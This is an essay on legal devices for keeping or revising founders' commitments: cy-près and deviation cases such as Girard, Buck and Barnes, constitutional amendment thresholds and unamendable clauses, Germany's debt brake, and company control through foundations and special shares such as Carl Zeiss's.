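US courts have two doctrines for changing a charity's terms. Cy-près lets them redirect a gift to a purpose close to the original one. Deviation lets them change other terms, such as where a charity operates or how many trustees it has. The tests for both have loosened since the mid-twentieth century, at least in the model laws and in the Restatements, the American Law Institute's influential summaries of the law.

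| Doctrine | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Cy-près | The purpose is impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor also had a broader charitable intention | The purpose may also be wasteful, and courts generally presume the broader intention |
| Deviation | Obeying the term is impossible or illegal, or would defeat or substantially impair the purpose because of circumstances the donor did not anticipate | The change would further the purpose in circumstances the donor did not anticipate |

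States have adopted the newer tests unevenly. The change to deviation matters because the newer test requires trustees to prove less. Under the older test, they have to show that the donor's rule is defeating the donor's purpose. Under the newer one, they need only show that they could serve that purpose better without the rule, which ambitious trustees will nearly always believe.

### Money for abolition after abolition

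Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left nine trustees $10,000 to "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery" and another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. His executor asked the court whether the gifts were valid, and some of his heirs argued that they were not. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. The heirs then argued that Jackson had wanted to free slaves, not to feed or educate them, and that his purpose had been achieved.

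The Massachusetts court disagreed. Jackson had set no end date and had hoped the trustees would become a permanent organisation. The judges also thought people would need teaching against cruelty and the love of domination for as long as those existed, and cited earlier cases in which leprosy charities had continued after leprosy disappeared. They directed the larger gift to a society that ran schools for freed slaves. The remaining $1,049.90 of the smaller gift went to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

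The court avoided keeping an outdated purpose, but it may have chosen the wrong replacement. Four of the seven trustees who had accepted the trust, including Jackson's brother, wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000 and spend the rest on winning Black men the vote, which they believed Jackson would have preferred. In *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), the court removed all four, ruling that a political purpose could not be charitable.

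The trustees were probably right about Jackson. In the same will he had left $5,000 to secure laws giving women the vote and other civil rights, and the court had struck that gift down in 1867 because changing the law was not a charitable purpose. Jackson had picked trustees who understood him and given them wide discretion to act "without any responsibility to any one", but he could not authorise them to do something the law did not allow a charity to do.

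### Girard's white orphans

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant and banker, died in 1831 and left a fortune to the city to run a boarding school for "poor white male orphans". In the 1950s William Ashe Foust, a Black eight-year-old, applied. The opinion in *Girard Estate* records that the city board running the school turned him down because he was not white. His mother went to court for him, and the mayor joined her.

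Cy-près offered little help against Girard's rule. Under that doctrine, courts consider whether a term still works, not whether it is cruel. Philadelphia still had poor white orphans, so the rule could still be followed. In *Pennsylvania v. Board of Directors of City Trusts* (1957), the US Supreme Court relied on the Constitution instead. It held that the board was a state agency and so could not exclude Black children.

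The Supreme Court sent the case back to Pennsylvania without ordering the school to admit anyone. A local court there kept the racial rule and replaced the trustees with private ones. According to *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown*, a later federal opinion, the new trustees went on excluding Black boys, and Pennsylvania's highest court approved the arrangement. Federal judges eventually decided that the state was still too deeply involved. A decree of July 1967, held by the National Archives, barred the school from refusing poor male orphans solely because they were not white. The first Black pupils entered in 1968.

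Here the error was keeping a rule that should have been dropped, and correcting it took more than a decade of litigation, even though the mayor supported the boy. The outcome also depended on Girard's choice of trustee. According to one opinion in *Pennsylvania v. Brown*, he took the risk that the Constitution might later change when he gave the state a major role. If he had named private trustees in 1831, the case against them would have been much harder to win. The decree left his other terms in place, so the school remained reserved for poor boys who had lost a parent.

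### A rich county and a poor gallery

Beryl Buck lived in Marin County, north of San Francisco, and died in 1975. All five of her wills restricted her charitable money to Marin. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes how that restriction came to be challenged. Her estate valued her oil shares at about $11.7 million for tax purposes, and in 1979 Shell bought them for $253 million. By then Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court for permission to spend some of it in four neighbouring counties. The foundation argued that spending everything in Marin had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient", though it did not claim that the county had run out of needs.

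Marin County, the attorney general, Buck's former lawyer and a council of local charities all opposed the change. The judge refused to hear evidence about needs elsewhere. The foundation still had to show that grants in Marin did less good than they could, so its staff testified against work it had praised for years, which infuriated the charities it had paid to do that work. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation gave up and resigned as trustee. The court then denied the petition. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees.

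People still disagree about whether the court decided correctly. John Simon, a Yale law professor, argued that Buck never knew how large her gift would be and might have shared the unexpected money with Marin's neighbours. The court found that she wanted the gift kept in Marin however large it was. That finding seems right on the evidence of five wills, although a judge who cared only about need would have spent the money elsewhere. Adding waste to the grounds for cy-près would probably not have changed the result. A grant is not wasted merely because it would do more good elsewhere, and a consultant had told the foundation in 1983 that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs.

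Buck's wording also left trustees more room than her critics admitted, because it limited where they could spend the money but not who could benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund* reported that in 1987 the court was choosing among 21 proposals for projects in Marin that would benefit "all humankind". The Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* reports that the new trustee has since given more than $1 billion within the county, and that the trust is still worth over $1 billion.

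Albert Barnes made his money from an antiseptic and spent it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. In 1922 he placed them in a foundation he set up as a school of art appreciation in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. His deed required the pictures to stay "in exactly the places" they occupied when he and his wife died. No picture could "ever be loaned, sold or otherwise disposed of" unless decay had made it worthless, as ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes Shaken Foundation* (2023) quotes the deed.

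Constant litigation and Barnes's limits on investment used up the endowment. In 2002 three Philadelphia foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved into the city and its board grew from five members to fifteen. The trustees asked for permission under both doctrines. Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board in January 2004 but wanted proof that moving was the least drastic remedy. He asked whether the foundation could raise $50 million or more by selling a country estate and art it kept in storage. That December he found that such sales would not stop the decline, and he allowed the gallery to move (*Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2004).

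If the gallery would otherwise have closed, Ott was right to save the collection by letting it move. But the would-be donors had created much of the need to move by making it a condition of their money. Goldman notes that without that condition the trustees would probably never have asked to move. Nobody with the power to demand evidence tried to find out whether the same donors would have paid to keep the gallery in Lower Merion. The attorney general supported the trustees, and Ott complained that the office "merely sat as second chair" to their lawyers. The same office had gone to court two years earlier to stop the Hershey Trust from selling its chocolate company, so it had the power to act. Three art students opposed the move as friends of the court, with no right to appeal. They and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation spent at least $1.5 million. According to the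 Center for Art Law's *The Friends of the Barnes* (2011), Ott ruled again in 2008 and 2011 that opponents had no standing.

Buck and Barnes both tied their gifts to a place, but only Buck's restriction held. Barnes wrote far more rules, so the wording does not explain the difference. Buck's trust was rich, and it had determined opponents of change who were entitled to be heard. The Barnes trustees were running out of money, and the official who should have questioned them supported them.

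### Revision without a court

A settlor can also let somebody change the terms without going to court. Like most community foundations, which pool gifts from many donors for one area, the San Francisco Foundation had a "variance power", a clause in its own rules that let it alter the purposes of gifts in this way. Using it required a unanimous vote of the foundation's distribution committee. In January 1984 four members voted to loosen the Marin restriction, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation went to court instead. The lawyer who drafted Buck's will testified that he had never heard of the power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. A settlor who appoints an existing institution as trustee should read its rules as carefully as the deed.

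Private trusts that last for centuries need such devices more, because they have no cy-près. One is the trust protector, a person or committee outside the board of trustees to whom the deed gives specified powers, which may include removing trustees, vetoing payments, moving the trust to another state and amending its terms. A protector can act in weeks, without publicity or millions in legal fees. However, a protector who can rewrite anything is in effect a new settlor, and a beneficiary who wins over that protector gains control of the trust. The deed should therefore list which terms the protector may change. It should also specify who can remove the protector and, since state laws differ, whether the protector owes the beneficiaries the same duties as a trustee.

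Decanting is easier to overlook, because the deed need not mention it. Suppose a deed lets trustees pay capital to any of the settlor's descendants at their discretion, but forbids them to sell the family farm. The trustees set up a second trust for the same descendants, leave out the ban and transfer everything to it. They have neither breached nor amended the old deed, but the trust it governs is now empty. New York passed the first statute allowing this in 1992, and most states have followed. The laws usually require notice to beneficiaries, and a settlor can generally prohibit decanting in the deed. The Uniform Trust Decanting Act, a model law of 2015, does not apply to wholly charitable trusts, so a founder who wants charitable trustees to have this flexibility must provide it another way.

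### Purpose, rule or procedure

Making a trust's terms more specific may not keep its purpose alive, and can leave a court with a more distant substitute when that purpose can no longer be carried out. The Massachusetts court in Jackson's case discussed two old English gifts for freeing slaves that show this. In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 "to redeem poor slaves" without saying which slaves or where. By 1827 the fund had grown a hundredfold, and after Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies, a court used the money to build schools there for the freed people. Thomas Betton had limited his gift to slaves in Turkey and on the Barbary coast. When there were none left to ransom, the judge refused to send the money to the colonies because Betton's words did not cover them, and it went to charity schools in England and Wales.

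But a broad purpose also gives trustees wide discretion. Barnes's stated purpose was to promote education and the appreciation of fine art, which nearly any museum could claim to do. The trustees used it to justify leaving Lower Merion in 2004. In 2023 they won permission to lend some of the paintings, after arguing that loans would serve the same purpose and that Barnes himself had lent works (Barnes Foundation, 2023). Goldman writes that he almost never did, and only grudgingly.

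Rules, by contrast, are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a picture has been moved, so trustees cannot break a plain rule unnoticed. This makes rules a good defence against mission drift, but they cope poorly with events the settlor did not imagine. Franklin's lending rules were easy to check, but his trust still ran short of borrowers.

A settlor can get some of the benefit of both by giving the reason for each rule and saying which rules are essential. Under the older Restatement, a court may let a charity sell its land and rebuild elsewhere even if the settlor expressly forbade it, but not if staying on that land was an essential part of the purpose. So "never move the gallery" might not have kept Barnes's gallery where it was. Ott would have found it much harder to set aside a sentence explaining that the teaching depended on that building and its gardens, and that Barnes would rather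 sell pictures than leave. Without such a sentence, the trustees could argue that "exactly the places" referred to how the pictures hung in relation to one another. The court accepted this, and the Philadelphia gallery reproduces the old arrangement in a new building. Dale suggests that Buck could have added a line saying that she wanted the Marin limit whatever her estate was worth, which might have spared her trust the trial.

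A settlor's explanations cover only the problems the settlor can imagine, so the deed also needs a procedure for the rest. Barnes wrote one that would pass the collection to an existing institution in or near Philadelphia if running the trust ever became impossible. The trust instead ran short of money, which made it hard but not impossible to run, so his instructions never took effect. He would have done better to say what the trustees should sell first, how low the endowment could fall before they had to act, and who could argue against them in court at the trust's expense.

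## Setting how hard the terms are to change

A charter that lets people change its terms must also set how hard they are to change. Trusts offer little evidence on this, because most leave changes to a court. Almost every national constitution has its own amendment rule, and scholars have compared these rules using records going back to 1789.

### Supermajorities

Ginsburg and Melton (2014) find in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that most countries require between a simple majority and three quarters of the legislature to amend the constitution. Two thirds is the most common threshold.

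Suppose nine trustees vote on changes to a charter. Each supports a good change with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and each decides independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them vote yes is C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), where p is 0.7 or 0.3 and C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. Adding up every result that reaches the threshold gives these chances:

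| Votes needed | A good change passes | A bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to seven stops nearly all bad changes, but it also stops more than half of the good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if a bad change does at least 4.6 times as much harm as a good change does good. Going from five votes to six is justified once that ratio reaches 2.3, but going from six to seven requires a ratio of almost 13, so the seventh vote makes sense only for terms whose loss would be disastrous.

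These figures are for a single vote, but people can propose the same change again. If the trustees consider it afresh every year for ten years, a bad change has a 65% chance of passing at some point under the five-vote rule and a 4% chance under the seven-vote rule. A good change is almost certain to pass eventually under either rule. A high threshold therefore does much less damage if trustees consider the change afresh each time, because it mostly delays good changes rather than blocking them.

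These results depend heavily on trustees voting independently, but trustees read the same briefings and talk to each other. If all nine always voted alike, a good change would pass 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time at every threshold, so requiring more votes would achieve nothing. Capture also makes votes move together. If an outsider controls three of the nine and uses them to support a bad change, the change passes 58% of the time with five votes needed and 7% with seven. But the seven-vote rule also lets those three block any change. Myanmar's generals relied on this kind of veto. The 2008 constitution gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three quarters of all members to amend its main provisions.

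A threshold can also rise over time, as it does for stockholders who want to override Anthropic's trust. This lets people correct the founders' early mistakes before the terms become harder to change.

### More than one body, more than one vote

Many constitutions also require several bodies to agree to a change. Under Article V of the US Constitution, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it. That is 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 can block an amendment. In the 2020 census, the 13 least populous states, from Wyoming to Idaho, had 14.6 million of the country's 331.4 million people, which means that states with 4.4% of the population can block an amendment that all the other states support.

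Amending the US Constitution requires ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so the 13 least populous states could block an amendment. They rarely act together, since they include both Vermont and Wyoming, which agree on little. The 38 least populous states, with only about 40% of the population, could also ratify an amendment against the wishes of the other 12, if it first got through Congress. A threshold that counts states is therefore a poor guide to how many people agree. A founder who gives several bodies a veto each should likewise ask whom each one represents, and whether the same people appoint them all.

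Countries tend to make their constitutions hard to amend by requiring either a large majority or the consent of several bodies. Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, finds that 89% of countries that need only one body's consent require at least two thirds of its votes, while only 52% of those that need three bodies' consent set a threshold that high. A series of simple majorities can still be hard to win. In Australia, an amendment needs majorities in both houses of parliament, then approval in a referendum by a majority of voters nationally and in most states. By 2023, voters had approved only 8 of 45 proposals.

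Norway's 1814 constitution requires an election between the proposal of an amendment and the decision on it. The amendment must be proposed to one parliament and published, and a parliament elected later decides by a two-thirds vote. Voters can therefore find out about the change before they choose the people who will decide on it. A majority that exists only because of a scandal or a panic may be gone by then. Even with this rule, Norway has made 316 amendments, in 67 different years, according to a count cited by Ginsburg and Melton. A foundation could copy the rule by requiring two votes at least a year apart, with some board seats up for renewal in between.

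Delay can also work without an election, because a waiting period between a vote and its effect gives opponents time to organise or go to court. A ban on any change before a set date is riskier. Elkins and colleagues mention a Bolivian constitution of 1828 that forbade all amendment until 1838, but Bolivia adopted a new constitution in 1831. The US Constitution had a narrower ban that held. It prevented any amendment before 1808 from affecting the clause that protected the import of slaves, and Congress outlawed the imports from the first day the Constitution allowed.

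### Review dates and end dates

All these devices apply only when somebody proposes a change, whereas a scheduled review takes place whether or not anybody wants it. New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 called for a new convention every seven years, later changed to ten (Friedman 2014, *The Endurance of State Constitutions*). The convention of 1791 made large revisions, including a clearer separation of powers. Voters then rejected further conventions for decades.

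Fourteen US states ask voters at set intervals, usually every ten or twenty years, whether to call a constitutional convention. Voters usually say no, as they did in New York in 2017, Alaska in 2022 and Rhode Island in 2024. A convention can reopen the whole constitution, so even people who want one change may vote no to protect the rest. A founder could avoid this problem by scheduling a separate review of each term.

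A sunset clause, such as Jefferson's 19-year limit, usually applies to the rule itself. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms puts the end date on the exception instead. It lets a legislature override certain rights, but the override lapses after five years unless the legislature passes it again. No Canadian legislature can normally sit for longer than five years, so there is usually an election before a renewal. For a ban on something dangerous, it seems better to put the end date on exemptions than on the ban, because the ban then stays in place by default and anyone who wants to keep an exemption has to justify it again each time it expires.

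### Whether flexible constitutions last longer

Elkins and colleagues mainly asked why some constitutions outlive others. For each year a constitution was in force, they recorded features of its text and events that might threaten it, then estimated how much each raised or lowered the risk that the constitution would end.

Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects on how long constitutions lasted. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. This is because rulers who dislike a limit have less reason to discard the whole constitution if they can easily amend it. For example, the first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen states to consent to any amendment, and Rhode Island alone defeated a proposed import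 duty. The drafters of 1787 ignored the amendment procedure and wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it.

Constitutions in democracies also lasted longer if the public had ratified them through a referendum or an elected convention, though a referendum made no such difference in dictatorships. The proposed explanation is that people who helped to adopt a constitution are more likely to know what it says and to notice when a ruler breaks it. To protest, they also need to expect that others will join them, and a written rule that everyone knows helps them agree on when a ruler has gone too far.

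The researchers had expected detailed constitutions to be replaced sooner, because they seemed harder to adapt, but those with longer texts survived slightly longer. Friedman summarises the explanation given in the researchers' 2009 book, which is also the source of the life expectancy of about 19 years. Negotiators who work out the details settle disputes that vague wording would only postpone. They also don't want to waste the effort they have put in, and groups with a stake in particular provisions have a reason to keep the text up to date. Barnes's trust deed was also very detailed, but his gallery still moved. One difference is that his trustees had to persuade a judge before changing a rule, while a parliament can revise an outdated article itself, so detail is probably less dangerous when somebody can amend it.

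The gap between 70% and 13% may not be entirely due to the amendment rules, because countries with calm politics may choose easy rules and would keep their constitutions anyway. More importantly for a founder, a document can outlast the promises in it. Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814, but in that time Norwegians have turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy, given women the vote and repealed a ban on Jews entering the country. Nearly everyone would now call these changes improvements. But a founder who cares about one particular promise, such as a ban on weapons work, would want to know how often such promises survive, and the study doesn't measure this.

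In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton, two of the same researchers, argue that "amendment culture" predicts change better than the formal rule does. They measure this culture by how often a country amended its previous constitution. Across 790 constitutions, their measures of the rules never had a statistically significant effect, and the estimated effect was often the opposite of what they expected. If this is right, it also weakens the 2007 study's finding, because that study estimated how easy a constitution was to amend from the amendment rates associated with different rules.

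Their measure of culture, a country's earlier amendment rate, has a weakness, because that rate also depends on the country's earlier rules. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that by this measure the United States has a "fossilized" culture, since nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required unanimity, which may explain the lack of amendments better than American culture does.

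Tsebelis argues that the studies that found no effect looked for the wrong pattern. Countries with rigid constitutions should all amend them rarely, but countries with flexible ones should vary widely in how often they do, because people may not want amendments even when the procedure is easy. Data from 103 democracies fit this. The study's scale of rigidity runs from about 0.5 to 1.75, and the fitted line implies that a country at 0.5 amends its constitution in about 37% of years and a country at 1.5 in about 7%. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where a ruler may not need to follow the written procedure. The disagreement is also partly about measurement, because the correlation between Tsebelis's index of rigidity and theirs is only 0.09.

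Tsebelis's account is more convincing, mainly because it explains why earlier studies got weak results. It implies that a founder who sets a high threshold for amendments will probably see fewer of them, but that a low threshold won't make a complacent board revise a rule that has stopped working. A scheduled review is a better remedy for complacency.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

An unamendable clause forbids a change however many people support it. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found at least one such clause in 17% of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988 and 54% of those from 1989 to 2013. These clauses protect things such as human rights, minority rights and the official religion.

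Roznai (2014) notes that constitutional clauses forbidding certain amendments usually don't forbid their own amendment, so a legislature can first repeal the clause and then make the change it prohibited. He finds that this works in practice. A founder who wants to prevent it has to make the clause forbid changes to itself as well.

Fortunately, one such clause never took effect. In early 1861, after seven slave states had seceded, Congress tried to keep the others by proposing the Corwin Amendment. It would have barred any future amendment that let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making this protection "express, and irrevocable". Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the Corwin Amendment had been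 ratified, opponents of slavery would have had to repeal it first or argue that it was never binding. Two thirds of the members voting in each house supported it, while the enslaved people it concerned had no vote, so a supermajority does not guarantee that a rule deserves to be permanent.

Germany's clause is much better designed. Article 79(3) of its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the division of the country into federal states or the basic principles of a democratic and social state. Its drafters had good reason to distrust supermajorities, because in 1933 two thirds of the parliament had voted to let Hitler's government make laws without parliamentary approval. The clause protects a few broad principles and leaves nearly everything else open to amendment. The constitution can also be replaced, since under Article 146 it will lapse when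 the German people freely adopt a new one.

The Federal Constitutional Court has read the clause narrowly. In 1970 it upheld, over three dissents, an amendment that allowed secret surveillance of telephones and mail without court review. No German government since 1949 has tried to abolish democracy, so the clause has not been tested against the danger its drafters had in mind. Its record suggests that a narrow unamendable clause does little harm, but is weaker evidence that such a clause would stop a determined regime.

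India's Supreme Court created a limit on amendments that the constitution's text does not contain. In *Kesavananda Bharati* in 1973, the court ruled by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any provision but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The judges did not give a complete list of what this includes. Two years later, after a judge had found Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law, her government pushed through an amendment to put the prime minister's election beyond the reach of the courts. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, although it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1980 it struck down another amendment, which had declared parliament's amending power unlimited.

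These rulings stopped a government from removing limits on itself. But in 2015 the court used the same doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians a part in appointing senior judges, which left the judges in control of appointments. The judges may have been right that politicians would abuse the power, but they were also ruling on their own power, and no one could overrule them.

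Honduras had one of the strictest unamendable clauses. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term in their lives and forbade amending that limit. People who promoted re-election could lose their citizenship and, under the penal code, face five to ten years in prison. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya called for a referendum on convening an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted a second term, and the army removed him from office.

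Six years later, the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set the limit aside. According to Marsteintredet (2015), *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*, the judges held that the punishments violated free speech and that the ban itself conflicted with human rights treaties. They accepted that the ban had once been reasonable, but said it was no longer needed because democracy had become stable since 1982. The petitions came from a former president and from fifteen members of congress, almost all from the governing party.

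The judges who decided this were hardly neutral. In 2012 congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had removed four Supreme Court judges, and by the time of the ruling Hernández was president of the country. *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber’s Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* calls the removals illegal and notes that they changed four of the chamber's five seats. Hernández won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

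There was a reasonable case for changing the Honduran clause, and a truth commission set up after the 2009 coup had recommended removing it, partly because it seemed to rule out any new constitution. But the drafters had made it a crime even to argue for re-election, so people could not make that case openly. Change was still possible through the court, which favoured whoever could choose the judges. In Honduras, as in India, the court's interpretation of the constitution was binding. A founder who writes an unamendable clause therefore gives great power to the people who interpret it, and should take as much care over how they are appointed as over the clause itself.

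### Why a parliament cannot usually bind the next one

An ordinary law is a much weaker commitment than a constitution. In Britain, Parliament can repeal any law by a simple majority, and if two laws conflict, the later one normally prevails. The usual justification is that every Parliament has the same power to make law. If one Parliament could forbid later ones to repeal an act, the later ones would have less power.

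In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), the Court of Appeal held that Parliament could not stop a later Parliament from changing the law. A 1919 act had set rules on compensation for land taken by the government and said that inconsistent provisions would have no effect. A 1925 act was less generous, and a landowner argued unsuccessfully that the 1919 rules still applied.

Some courts accept an exception for rules about the "manner and form" in which a legislature must act. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales, in Australia, passed a law that prohibited abolishing its upper house without a referendum. The law applied the same requirement to its own repeal, which closed the gap that Roznai describes. A year later, after a change of government, both houses voted for abolition without holding a referendum. The courts stopped them in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v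 Trethowan*. Voters chose to keep the upper house when a referendum was held in 1961.

The referendum requirement held because a higher law supported it. An act of the British Parliament required colonial legislatures to follow the manner and form set by existing law. It is less clear that Britain's own Parliament can bind itself in this way. In 2011 it passed an act that generally required the votes of two thirds of the House of Commons for an early election. In 2019 the government failed three times to reach that number, then got its election through a short new act that needed only a simple majority.

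A company's published policy has much the same weakness as an ordinary law. The board that adopted it can usually drop it at the next meeting, and a sentence promising never to do so adds little, because the board can delete that too. Google's AI principles had this weakness. To bind later boards, founders need a constraint outside the board's sole control, such as a charter that directors cannot amend alone or a contract with an outsider who can sue. They can then take the manner-and-form approach, specifying who must agree to a change and how much notice those people must get, without having to settle the right decision permanently.

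### Germany loosens its debt brake

Even a constitutional rule can give way quickly under enough pressure. In 2009 Germany wrote a "debt brake" into the Basic Law, which limited the federal government's new borrowing to 0.35% of gross domestic product (GDP) in normal times. Supporters wanted to stop politicians from spending money that later taxpayers would have to repay, a temptation that the drafters could foresee.

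For a time, the brake was very effective. In 2021 the government moved €60 billion of borrowing authority left over from the pandemic into a climate fund for use in later years. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, then in opposition, went to court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) held that the exception for emergencies applied year by year, so the government could not save up emergency borrowing for later. It also held that parliament had to pass a supplementary budget before the end of the year it covered. The ruling removed the €60 billion and, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Former German govt party files lawsuit*, was a key step towards the collapse of the government.

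The Christian Democrats campaigned against a wider reform of the debt brake and won the election of 23 February 2025. Within weeks their leader, Friedrich Merz, was proposing to loosen it so that Germany could rearm, as European governments had begun to doubt that the United States would go on defending them. He needed two thirds of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. In the new Bundestag, the far-right Alternative for Germany and the far-left Die Linke would together hold 216 of 630 seats, just over a third and enough to block any constitutional amendment. But the new Bundestag was not due to meet until 25 March, so Merz sought the votes in the old one.

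Both of those parties asked the Constitutional Court to stop the vote. Adnkronos' *Germany, Constitutional Court, outgoing Bundestag can decide on spending package* (2025) reports that the court refused, holding that the outgoing Bundestag kept its full powers until the new one met. On 18 March the old Bundestag passed the amendment with 513 votes, 24 more than it needed, according to Euronews (2025). The upper house, the Bundesrat, approved it three days later with 53 votes, when 46 were needed.

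The supermajority rule did change what passed. Merz and his Social Democratic partners needed the Greens' votes in the old Bundestag, which let the Greens bargain. Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025) sets out the result. The original plan exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake. The Greens extended the exemption to civil protection, intelligence, computer security and aid to countries under illegal attack. They also secured €100 billion for climate spending from a new €500 billion infrastructure fund, which will run for twelve years. They failed to raise the defence threshold to 1.5%. A two-thirds rule gives bargaining power to whichever group holds the last few votes needed, and the group may use it to improve a change, to win concessions in return for its votes, or both.

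Germans may think they lost a good commitment or escaped an outdated one, depending on how they judge the threat and the spending. The country had a strong reason to rearm, and the old limit could have made that much harder. But the large infrastructure fund was less obviously a response to an emergency, and Merz's voters had been told to expect something different. The amendment didn't make the rest of the debt brake easy to change. In July 2026, n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported that a commission advising on further reform was split, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) described the governing parties as divided too.

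Under Norway's rule, Merz could not have done this. The old Bundestag could only have received the proposal, and members elected after voters had seen it would have made the decision. That would have been fairer to the voters, but Germany might have had to wait years to rearm. A board faces a smaller version of the same choice when its members are about to leave. A founder could bar amendments between the selection of new directors and their first meeting, except for emergency amendments that lapse unless the new board confirms them.

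## Placing control of a company outside its investors

In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, so anyone who buys a majority of the votes can replace a board that keeps an expensive promise. A founder who wants the promise to last has to put those votes, or a power to override them, where investors cannot buy them. Founders usually do this with a foundation, a trust or a special share.

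### How the three forms work

A foundation or trust can control a company without owning all of it, usually through two classes of shares with different voting rights. If the foundation's shares carry ten votes each and the investors' shares carry one, a foundation that owns a quarter of all the shares has 77% of the votes. It keeps a majority as long as it owns more than one eleventh of the shares, so the company could sell new one-vote shares to investors until it had almost 2.75 times as many shares as before. If every share had one vote, a foundation with 51% would lose its majority once the company issued 2% more shares to investors.

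Some German founders separate voting rights from dividends. *Unternehmensverbundene Stiftung zur Sicherung des Unternehmens* (Hoffmann-Becking, 2014) describes companies in which a charitable foundation owns more than 90% of the shares and receives the dividends but has no votes. A second, much smaller body holds the remaining shares and all the votes. The engineering company Bosch works this way. One reason for this arrangement is that a German charity that runs a business loses its exemption from corporation tax.

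A special share carries little or no right to profits. The company's articles give the holder some other right, such as appointing directors or blocking a takeover, and company law usually prevents the other shareholders from removing that right without the holder's consent. OpenAI's Class N shares and Anthropic's Class T shares let their holders appoint directors.

| Form | What it locks | Who can undo it | Money for growth |
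|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation with voting control | The power to elect the board, and often a ban on selling the company | The foundation's board, usually with a public supervisor's approval | Profits, loans and sales of low-vote shares, if the charter allows them |
| Trust with voting control | The power to elect the board, though the trustees may be free to sell | The trustees, unless a court stops them | The same as for a foundation |
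| Special share | Only the rights written into the share | The holder, by agreeing to a change or by not using the right | Ordinary share sales, with few limits |

### Ernst Abbe's statute

Ernst Abbe, a physicist and partner in Carl Zeiss's optical workshop in Jena, Germany, set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889. Two years later it became the workshop's sole owner. It also acquired part of the Schott glassworks and, in 1919, the rest. According to the foundation's *Statute*, Abbe wrote a 122-paragraph statute in 1896 to replace the founding charter, which had 17 paragraphs.

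Abbe's *Gesammelte Abhandlungen III*, a volume of his papers, explains why he wanted to put both businesses permanently under "impersonal" ownership, much as an aristocratic family might entail an estate so that no heir could sell it. He thought personal owners could not be relied on to keep up generous social duties for ever. He also said his aim was to improve the legal position of everyone who worked at the businesses, not to promote charity.

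The statute therefore gave employees rights. The encyclopedia article *Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung* lists a minimum income, pensions, profit sharing and a nine-hour day. Abbe let the firms reduce pensions, sick pay and severance pay only if paying in full would endanger the business and the firms met one of two numerical tests. The first was making losses in at least three of the previous five years while the reserve fund stood below two thirds of a year's spending. The second was for most of the reserve to fall below one third of a year's spending. The firms had to restore the benefits after three years without a loss, once the reserve had recovered. If the workers lost benefits, the managers had to accept cuts too.

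This is a good way to let successors drop a promise for a good reason but not for a bad one. An accountant could check whether the firm met the test, and the managers who decided to cut would share the cost. It worked in theory because Abbe could express the good reason as a sum of money, which is much harder to do for a promise about weapons. Even so, a revision that took effect in 1906, a year after his death, removed or reworded these clauses.

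Abbe gave control of the foundation to the government department responsible for the University of Jena. The department appointed a commissioner, who could inspect the firms' books, settle disagreements among their managers and veto large investments. Abbe told the officials to follow his intentions and to give the state's interests no more weight than the law required a private person to give them.

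This protected the firms from private investors but exposed them to changes of regime. The Nazi governor of the region took over the foundation's administration in 1935. After the war, authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the Jena factories, and the foundation set up a new legal seat in Heidenheim, in the west. The statute gave the optical works' managers authority if the proper government department ever ceased to exist, and managers who had gone west relied on this clause to claim that they acted for the foundation.

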